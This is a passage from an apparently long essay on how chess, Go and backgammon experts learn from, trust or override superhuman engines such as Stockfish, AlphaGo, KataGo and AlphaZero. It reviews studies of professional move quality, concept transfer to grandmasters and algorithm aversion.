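| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 |

Players recognised full-strength Stockfish as an engine in three quarters of its games, but they judged Maia to be human about as often as the actual human opponent. Much of this difference may be due to playing strength alone. The human opponent and Maia were weaker than most participants, while full-strength Stockfish beat nearly everyone, so a player who guessed "engine" whenever she was losing badly would often have been right. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Most participants were club players, and grandmasters might do better.

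Weakened Stockfish drew more remarks about strange or illogical moves than any other opponent, including full-strength Stockfish. Some players also accused the human opponent of being an engine because he made simple mistakes. There is therefore little reason to think a move is good just because it looks like a computer's. It may come from a calculation too deep to follow, or from a program that is playing badly, as at the end of Deep Blue's first game.

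### Where overriding the engine is legal

Correspondence chess offers a rare test of whether people can still improve on engines. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use any engine. A player can always follow the engine or overrule it when she thinks she knows better.

Before engines were strong, results in the correspondence chess world championship varied widely. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*).

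Edwards also explains how he used to beat opponents who relied on engines. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling and keeping an extra pawn. Edwards saw that this led to an ending in which the defender could block every path forward, making the extra pawn worthless. The engines could not search far enough to find this blockade. He moved a rook instead, reached a different ending and won on move 77. His decision met the condition for a good override because he knew something specific that the engines' evaluation had left out.

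He thinks neural networks have almost closed this gap. In his world championship final he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance a pawn one square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He chose another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

Since then, wins have become very rare at the top. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that the 33rd world championship final produced 126 draws and 10 wins, and that all 10 wins occurred because one player died suddenly. Ten people shared the title. In the following final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, notes with regret that all of them were draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that around 98% of games in many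 correspondence tournaments are draws. He has organised a trial of a scoring system that divides the points for a draw unequally when one side finishes with more material.

These figures do not prove that the human partner contributes nothing. Good play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so two excellent partnerships would draw whatever the people in them contributed. But overriding an engine to win is only worthwhile if it occasionally works, and in the last two finals nobody has won a game against a living opponent. Nobody has lost a game by overriding the engine either, so players may be following it nearly all the time or departing from it only where the choice makes no difference.

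As late as 2017, Campbell said that people and computers together were better than either alone, and that this was definitely true in chess. The 2005 freestyle tournament supported his claim, but recent correspondence results show no sign of such an advantage. Ciancarini and Pareschi caution that playing better with a machine's help does not show that the pair is better than the machine alone. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, in tournaments for human and engine teams, and in tournaments between engines. They found that adopting AI made people's traditional chess skills obsolete as a source of advantage.

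### Playing the engine's moves without the engine

Players may not consult an engine during ordinary tournament games, so they have to learn from it beforehand and remember what they learned. Top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides have checked. In the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve slow games.

The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical preparation "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top choice. A player who memorizes moves this way looks very strong until the opponent leaves the prepared line, and then has to find a plan in a position she has never understood. In *Wetware*, McShane (2022), also a grandmaster, admits that his "brain goes to sleep" while Stockfish is running. He finds he cannot remember its answers unless he has put a question to it first.

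His example of a good question comes from the US Junior Championship of July 2022. Andrew Hong, a 17-year-old grandmaster, had prepared a sharp opening and knew which reply the engine recommended for his opponent. In the shower, he wondered about another reply that a person might well choose. The engine would not have listed it because it loses by force, but the refutation is extremely complicated. Hong went back to the computer and worked out the refutation. His opponent thought for more than half an hour and played the reply Hong had wondered about.

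Engines calculate against the best reply, so the line they recommend may never occur against a person. It may also be a poor choice for a human player, who can easily do better in a slightly worse position where good moves are easy to find. If a position is worth half a pawn more than the alternative but requires six difficult moves in a row, a player who finds each of them 80% of the time will find all six only about a quarter of the time.

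Some elite players now choose second-best moves because they cause the opponent trouble. Jacobs describes a game from the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, answered a standard opening with a move that engines had long rated below the alternatives. Peter Leko, a former challenger who was commentating, said he had not seen it in 25 years. The opponent had to start thinking for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won.

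This is close to the poker professional's departure from her solver against a weak opponent. The player uses the engine to see how much worse a move is, then bets that the opponent's unfamiliarity will more than make up for it. The bet does not always succeed. Nakamura also chose a weaker but little-studied line at the same tournament, and only drew.

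## Go: how professionals adopted moves they had been taught to avoid

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Nobody can calculate from the opening to the end of the game, so professionals relied on general principles and corner sequences that players had refined over centuries. As with chess strategy, the result of a game is little help in judging an opening move.

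Before 2016, professionals had little reason to ask a machine for advice, because the best programs played at amateur level. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Lee and other experts expected him to win all five, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), but he lost 4–1.

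### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above Lee's stone on the fourth, pressing it towards the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it against a stone on the third line. The defender takes territory along the edge, and the attacker gains influence, meaning stones that face the centre and may help in later fights. A row of stones on the fourth line has three lines of territory beneath it, one more than a row on the third, so players traditionally thought a shoulder hit on the fifth line gave away too much.

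Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating in English, could not tell whether the move was good, and his co-host Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, was also surprised but soon called it beautiful and said he had never seen a human play such a move. He had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier and had since helped DeepMind test it, so he had better evidence of its strength than most spectators. Lee spent more than twelve minutes on his reply.

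One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from human games to predict a strong player's next move, and it gave move 37 a chance of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo used these predictions to decide which moves to search first, but it judged the resulting positions separately, partly with a second network that estimated who would win. It rated move 37, a shoulder hit, above moves that people were far more likely to play. Human experts find it harder to judge how good a move is separately from how unusual it is, because a move that no good player makes feels bad to them.

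AlphaGo won the game. After the match, Lee told The New York Times that AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones.

The fourth game, two games after move 37, showed that AlphaGo's strange moves were not always good. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's, a move that the program had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied with a mistake on move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then made several moves that lost points and gained nothing, and Lee won.

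### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

The early 3-3 invasion can arise in almost any game, unlike Move 37, which suited one particular position and seldom comes up again. To adopt the invasion, players had to reverse a rule they had learned as beginners.

Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, which lies on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. This leaves room for the opponent to invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The defender blocks on one side and the invader extends along the edge. After a few more moves, the invader has a small group in the corner that the defender can't capture, and the defender has a wall of stones facing outwards.

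Teachers told students not to invade the corner early. On a nearly empty board, a wall can support attacks and help enclose territory in any direction it faces, so it seemed worth more than the corner. They advised waiting until other stones had made the wall less useful.

Around New Year 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo played 60 online games against leading professionals and lost none. In some of them it invaded at the 3-3 point very early. In the traditional sequence, the invader then played two stones on the second line, which gained a little territory but made the defender repair the gaps in the defender's wall. AlphaGo usually skipped these moves and played elsewhere. This left weak points in the wall, which could become a target, and gave AlphaGo a head start in another part of the board.

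Professionals soon began to invade early too. A player who invades early but then adds the traditional second-line moves loses much of what makes the machine's idea work. The invasion is also not always right, because its value depends on which way the wall will face and which stones are already there. The backgammon players who learned to split without learning why had the same trouble judging when to slot.

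### Watching the machine and questioning it

Until 2017, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not use it to analyze other positions, so they had to guess how it would have answered a different reply. That changed when two free programs built on AlphaGo's published methods came out, an updated version of Leela in February 2017 and Leela Zero that October. For any position, Leela Zero displayed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to follow. KataGo, a later free program, also forecasts which player will end up owning each point on the board.

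In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used these dates to find out what had helped. They had Leela Zero choose its own move in each position from 1.3 million moves played between Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They then measured how much lower the winning chance was after the human's move than after the program's, a measure similar to centipawn loss in chess. The average loss was 3.52 percentage points.

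This loss hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee. It fell markedly after the release of Leela Zero, though only in each player's first 50 moves. Between those two events, professionals had every reason to believe that AlphaGo was stronger than they were, and they could see what it played, but this doesn't seem to have been enough to improve their own moves much.

Professional players doing compulsory military service in South Korea provided a comparison group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, during which professionals can play at most about one tournament a month and have no powerful computer to study with. Their moves did not improve after Leela Zero appeared, but they played so few games that a small improvement could have gone undetected.

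Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could see the program's reasoning process. The program shows a list of moves and percentages rather than reasons, but a player can get something like a reason by testing moves against it. If she doubts the 3-3 invasion, she can play the defender's most threatening reply and see how the program responds.

But open access also allowed far more practice than AlphaGo's published games did. Anyone with Leela Zero could play against it every day, check every move of their own games and repeat a position until they remembered the answer. Professionals may have improved through this practice and correction without learning why the moves were good. Comparing them with the soldiers can't show whether analysis or practice caused the improvement, because the soldiers lacked both, as well as regular tournaments.

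Choi and colleagues tested whether professionals improved simply because programs gave them an opponent that was always available. Crazy Stone, released in 2015, also provided this, but the researchers found no improvement in professional moves after its release. However, its rating was just under 2,000, while the best humans were at about 3,800, so a professional could learn little from playing it. The result makes it unlikely that practice against just any program was enough, but it does not show whether professionals improved by practising against a superhuman program or by studying its analysis.

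### How much professionals improved, and who improved most

Choi and colleagues scored 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals from several countries played from 2015 to 2019, concentrating on the first 30 moves of each game. Before Leela's release, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap was about 0.76 points smaller on average, a reduction of 30.5%. The improvement grew gradually, from about 0.2 points in the first three months to a maximum of about 1.3. Players also made about a third fewer errors, defined as moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least ten points.

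Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, depending on the statistical model. An earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reports a similar difference between countries: Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. AlphaGo had never played a match in Japan, and Japanese people searched for it online far less often. An expert the researchers interviewed said adoption was slower in Japan partly because people there regard Go as an art form.

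The researchers had no record of who used an engine or for how long, so these comparisons don't establish that younger players, or Chinese and Korean players, trusted the machine more. An older professional may have believed the analysis but had less time to study it, or more old habits to unlearn.

Grading players with one engine when they train with another of the same kind also risks circularity, because a player who copied an engine's errors would get a better mark. Game results are a more independent check. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% in the three years after that. Part of this increase probably came from the older group's aging. With other factors held constant, the increase was only 2.4 points, and better opening moves accounted for less than a fifth of that.

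After Leela's release, younger players became 3.1 percentage points more likely than older ones to play the program's first choice. Their lead was only 2.5 points for playing any of its top three moves and 1.8 points for any of its top five. This suggests that they were copying the top move in particular. If they had mainly learned what makes a move good, we might expect them to find the second- and third-best moves more often too.

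### Whether players only memorised

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence against pure copying. The study used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. By this measure, professionals improved very little over the first 66 years, then sharply after 2016 and 2017.

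The researchers also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the record. This move had been coming later over time, as expected when the record keeps growing, but it suddenly began coming earlier after superhuman programs appeared. The table compares the quality of these first new moves with that of all other moves. Quality is measured in percentage points of winning chance, relative to the other moves played before the programs appeared.

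| | Other moves | First new move of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points when they departed from known play, and that loss has nearly disappeared. Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may have improved decisions. But new moves remained slightly worse than other moves even after the loss shrank, so the figures support a weaker claim, that professionals had become much better at choosing new moves, or at finding out beforehand which ones were sound.

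Several tests suggest that professionals had not simply memorised moves from an engine. The improvement remained when the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had already departed from the record by move 21. Players also answered better just after an opponent had strayed from the engine's line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the engine had played against itself, dated as if they had come before AlphaGo. The rise in novelty hardly changed, whereas many of the professionals' moves would no longer have counted as new if they had merely been repeating the engine's games.

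These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole-board sequences, but they are less effective at ruling out the copying of corner sequences or rules of thumb. A corner sequence works in much the same way whatever is happening in the opposite corner, so a player can repeat it from memory in a whole-board position that no one has seen before. She can also learn a rule of thumb, such as leaving out the second-line moves after a 3-3 invasion, and apply it correctly in new games without knowing why it works. Either would raise her score on the moves that the study counts as her own.

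### New patterns, less variety

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often professionals used each corner pattern between 2003 and 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns together made up 8% to 13% of play. After the release of Leela, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%. The most common pattern of the new era had been almost unknown before, and it soon reached 18.7% of play.

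A second measure, the chance that two patterns picked at random from the same year are identical, rose from about 0.5% to 5%. This is equivalent to players choosing equally among 200 patterns at first and among 20 later.

Professionals therefore play more moves that are new in the history of Go, while their corner play has become more alike. Both can happen because a whole profession can replace its traditional patterns with the same few new ones. The games still differ because players combine these patterns in different ways and then have to think for themselves. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, for which they can't prepare.

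The strongest players converged most. By 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of corner play among the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% among the bottom tenth. The researchers think this is because it takes great skill to understand moves that come without an explanation. This is plausible, since a player has to know what to do when the opponent leaves the pattern, but the strongest players also have the most to gain from preparation and may do more of it. In the earlier study, weaker professionals improved their moves slightly more than the best did, so the players who followed the new patterns most closely were not the ones who improved most.

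The fact that professionals have converged on a few patterns doesn't show whether they are copying the moves or understand them. If those patterns are better, players who fully understand them will all choose them too. According to the engine, the new patterns give the two sides more equal results than the old ones did, which is what both players want from a standard sequence. The loss of variety would matter more if the engine were wrong about these patterns, because most professionals would then make the same mistake.

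### Changes that began before AlphaGo

Some changes in professional style are not due to superhuman advice. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers add a stone at a random point, see how KataGo's forecast of who will own each part of the board changes, and repeat this many times. If the forecasts for several groups and open areas shift together, the position has high tension, and a single move may affect all of them.

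Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. In a 2025 study of Go openings, Bret Beheim also dates part of the change to before AlphaGo.

Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began around the time of early programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far too weak to advise professionals on strategy, so they probably did not cause it. Styles also change without the influence of machines, as they did when New York's backgammon players took up the slot. Whatever happened in 2008 did not make professionals noticeably better by KataGo's standard, since their moves improved sharply only after 2016.

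Professionals after 2016 left more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, close to the amount Leela Zero leaves. But human errors still increase steadily through the late middle game, as unresolved fights accumulate. Players seem to have learned from the engines to enter complicated positions, but not to handle them as well as the engines do.

### The engine as teacher

Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean player ranked first in the world, has used an engine since 2017. In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, he says that when training, players used to replay a game together and debate which move had lost it. He thinks these discussions became almost meaningless once an engine could show the chance of winning after every move, because a move that lowers a player's chance from 60% to 40% is an error. He also uses the engine to predict opponents' early moves.

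By one count, 37.5% of Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's, but this doesn't measure how much he copies it, because many moves in Go are obvious replies that any professional would find. The 40% match rate in the 2023 study covers openings since 1950, most of them played before there was a superhuman engine to copy. And when several moves are nearly equal, a player can choose a different one from the engine's with almost no effect on their chance of winning.

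Some professionals say they follow engine moves they do not understand. This is often reasonable in the opening, because the engine's record is much better than theirs. As in chess, it is riskier when the move is good only if the professional can find a difficult continuation alone.

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, complained to The New York Times in 2024 that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had disappeared since AI came. The narrowing of corner patterns partly supports him. But before AI, professionals had long kept to their inherited patterns without improving much, and they now depart from known games earlier.

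### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

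Shin Jin-seo lost the first game against KataGo badly. 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, links the defeat to an early move by KataGo that Shin had not expected. The move seems to have upset his judgment of the position. He had a large lead and did not need to refute the move, since he could have given up a few points for a safe reply and still been well ahead. A strange move by a player who is behind also deserves less respect than one by a player who is level, because the player behind has to complicate the game and may have nothing better to try.

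The Guangzhou report describes a general difficulty in playing a superhuman opponent. A player may suspect a bluff or an oversight when a person starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, but when KataGo does the same, he is almost certain that it has an answer ready. This affects his nerves and his choice of strategy. Such deference is usually justified, although KataGo is known to misjudge whether some groups are safe. Kasparov deferred to Deep Blue in the same way when he resigned a drawn position.

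In the second game, Shin Jin-seo planned his play so that he would seldom have to decide whether to believe KataGo. He opened with a long, well-known corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The memorised moves helped because he knew what he wanted from them. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose, but he calmed himself and found the right move. He won by 4½ points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

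KataGo changed its opening again in the third game, and this time he played quietly. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on South Korean reports, says he had planned to avoid fights and build solid territory. He did not attack until move 80, then turned the resulting strength into territory and kept recounting the score until the end. He won by 11½ points and took the series 2–1.

People in the Go world had thought that even one win for Shin Jin-seo would be a success, because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap. Three games are too few to measure the remaining difference in strength precisely, and the time limits favoured Shin. But Shin, the best player in the world, needed a head start of about 17 points to compete with KataGo, and many professional games have a smaller winning margin than that.

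## Grandmasters learning AlphaZero's ideas

Go professionals could see which moves an engine preferred, but they had to work out the ideas behind those moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more direct method in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, preprint 2023). They searched AlphaZero's neural network for chess ideas that people lack, then tried to teach some of those ideas to four of the world's best players.

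Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although the program had never seen a human game. But the overlap may be smaller in a network's later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

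### A concept as a direction

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the position lies along it.

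For a concept that people already know, researchers can find the weights by collecting positions that contain it. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices. Its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If it has a reason for the preference, some concept should be more present along the preferred line, or less present if the plan is to avoid something. In the first case, the researchers look for the weights v that

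minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · a(t) ≥ v · b(t) at every step t,

where a(t) and b(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line. Minimising the sum makes most of the weights zero, which keeps irrelevant activations out of the concept.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 meet the condition because they give the preferred line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3. Weights of 0, 0 and −1 also meet it, with scores of −1 and −4. Since many sets of weights can satisfy one comparison, the researchers narrow them down by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the plan.

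### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the directions found this way represent something players already know, or apply to only one position. The researchers tried to avoid simple ideas by using only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the weaker one would score about 39% against the stronger.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when they trained it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

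The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games produce in the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than two in a hundred survived both filters. A concept that passed the novelty test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but grandmasters might still recognise it, since a player can know an idea and seldom use it.

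For each surviving concept, the researchers looked for more positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They used these positions as the puzzles for the grandmasters.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

According to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first, they chose a move and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave no verbal explanation and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

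| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error seems too small. Given how many scores rose and how many fell, it must be at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, rather than seven, though it is still unlikely to be pure luck.

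It is less clear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen strange answers, a grandmaster might only have learned to distrust the first move that came to mind, which would help on almost any puzzle in the set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves routinely. They do, but they seldom know that the position they are studying probably has a surprising answer.

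The researchers used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control when they taught a program, but they had no control group for the grandmasters. If other grandmasters had studied equally surprising positions that did not share a concept, and had improved less, the evidence that players learned specific concepts would be much stronger. Each player also received different concepts, so nobody can tell whether a concept that one player failed to learn was hard for everyone.

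Another difficulty is that the score counts only how often a player chose AlphaZero's move, so a different move counted as wrong even if it was almost as good. The researchers had selected positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose a different move, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been moves that another superhuman program would have played. Using an independent engine to measure how much worse each player's move was than the best one available would have shown whether the players were playing better or only more like AlphaZero.

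### Why the grandmasters missed the moves

In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to reorganise. It calculates that no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and so don't consider other ideas there. AlphaZero gives less importance to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They also point out that people play to beat particular opponents, who get tired and run short of time, while AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against itself.

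The Lichess post offers a simpler explanation: the grandmasters knew the ideas but could not calculate far enough to see that they worked. In its example puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop one square further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. White loses no time, because Black has spent a move on the pawn. The only difference is that the pawn is now one square further forward, which weakens the black king. Four moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its original square.

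Provoking a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues agree. The player who worked on this concept had to calculate several moves ahead to see that one pawn would decide whether a queen sacrifice worked. A few examples can't have made the player much better at calculating, yet the player's score rose from zero to two out of four. The examples may have shown the player which lines were worth calculating, which is useful to know but not quite a new concept.

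Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The other puzzle they describe involves a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. They compared the concept with ones that people have named and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, both of which are broad ideas in chess.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they accepted and admired AlphaZero's answers. They called ideas "clever" and "very nice", though one said a position was "very complicated" and that it was hard to understand what to do. They still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson. Unlike Go professionals using Leela Zero, they could not play their own move against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this option.

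### Skill and the demand for reasons

Weaker players may not need this kind of understanding before they accept advice. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, built a decision aid for chess and observed how people used it in an online experiment. Users who knew more about chess trusted the aid less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people with little expertise.

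An expert can reasonably distrust an adviser if she does not know how good it is. But a strong club player would lose to a modern chess engine as surely as a beginner would, so her extra skill gives her hardly any reason to overrule its choice of move. Her skill does make her more likely to understand an explanation of the move, and to notice if the explanation is wrong.

### The best player as a partner

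An engine's best move may not suit a player who has to find the next one herself, as in tournament chess. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using teams of two programs. In their tag-team version of chess, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two may not consult each other. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates online players at about the 20th percentile. The strong partner was either Leela or one of three engines the researchers designed to work with Maia.

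All three designs beat Leela's team, both in the tag-team game and in a second game where the strong partner names the type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The most successful design in the tag-team game considered who might play the next two moves and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's, although the same engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

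The quality of the moves shows how this happened. The new engine's own moves lowered its team's winning chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.16-point reduction from Leela's moves. But its weak partner, Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. This 0.84-point difference between the weak players was four times the 0.21-point difference between the engines.

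Some of that gain came from the engine making things easier for its partner, and some from it setting problems that the weak opponent failed to solve. Only the first would help a player whose opponents are all strong. A weak engine is not necessarily a good partner. When Hamade and colleagues put a second Maia in the senior role, its team did badly.

No people took part, and Maia could not ask for advice or refuse it. But the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, whom Hamade and colleagues cite, says that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he also often gives up the best move for one that suits the partner better. Leela is superhuman at choosing moves for itself, which is a different task from choosing moves that a weaker player can follow up.

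### Explanations in words

AlphaZero's lessons were moves, from which the grandmasters had to work out the general idea themselves. A language model can produce a written explanation of an idea, which would help ordinary players more. But the explanation may be wrong, or it may be true but unrelated to why the engine chose the move. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026, warn of both problems. They treat an explanation's correctness and its faithfulness to the reasoning behind the move as separate measures, and list faithful explanation among the topics that need more research.

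In the bishop puzzle, a language model might explain AlphaZero's move by saying that it brings the bishop to an active square. That is true, but it leaves out the pawn that the queen sacrifice depends on. A student who believed this explanation would learn to put bishops on active squares, and might trust the engine more for a reason that played no part in its calculation.

A player can test some explanations by changing the position. If the explanation is that the advanced pawn makes the sacrifice work, she can put the pawn back and run the engine again. The evaluation should then turn against White, as it does here. The explanation "it improves the bishop" is harder to test because it doesn't identify anything whose removal should change the engine's choice.

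Ciancarini and Pareschi found that explanations tied to specific evidence were more common in systems that combine a language model with an engine or with expert knowledge. The engine can supply the moves and evaluations, and the language model then puts them into words. This makes false statements about the position easier to catch, but the language model still chooses which of the engine's many lines to mention, and it may leave out the one that decided the move.

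## Forecasting experiments: losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

Psychologists have studied how people decide whether to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, never saw it make an obvious mistake.

This research grew out of studies comparing human forecasts with those of formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. By 1979 Robyn Dawes had gathered evidence that experts were also outperformed by simple linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a fixed weight and add up the results. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts this history and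 notes that experts often kept to their own judgment anyway. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for their predictions. Scholars had suggested many reasons, from a wish for perfect forecasts to a feeling that formulas are dehumanising, but mostly from anecdote.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

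Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people abandon an algorithm because they see it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used application details such as test scores and interview quality to forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model that used the same information.

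The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group forecast the results of 15 students and saw the true percentile after each forecast. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true percentiles, a third saw the model's forecasts alongside their own, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

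A later study used an easier task. Participants forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population rank and number of major airports. After ten practice rounds, they bet on a single forecast, which paid $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The larger of two runs had 1,036 online participants.

*An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* recalculate the results from the original data and give the number of people who chose the model.

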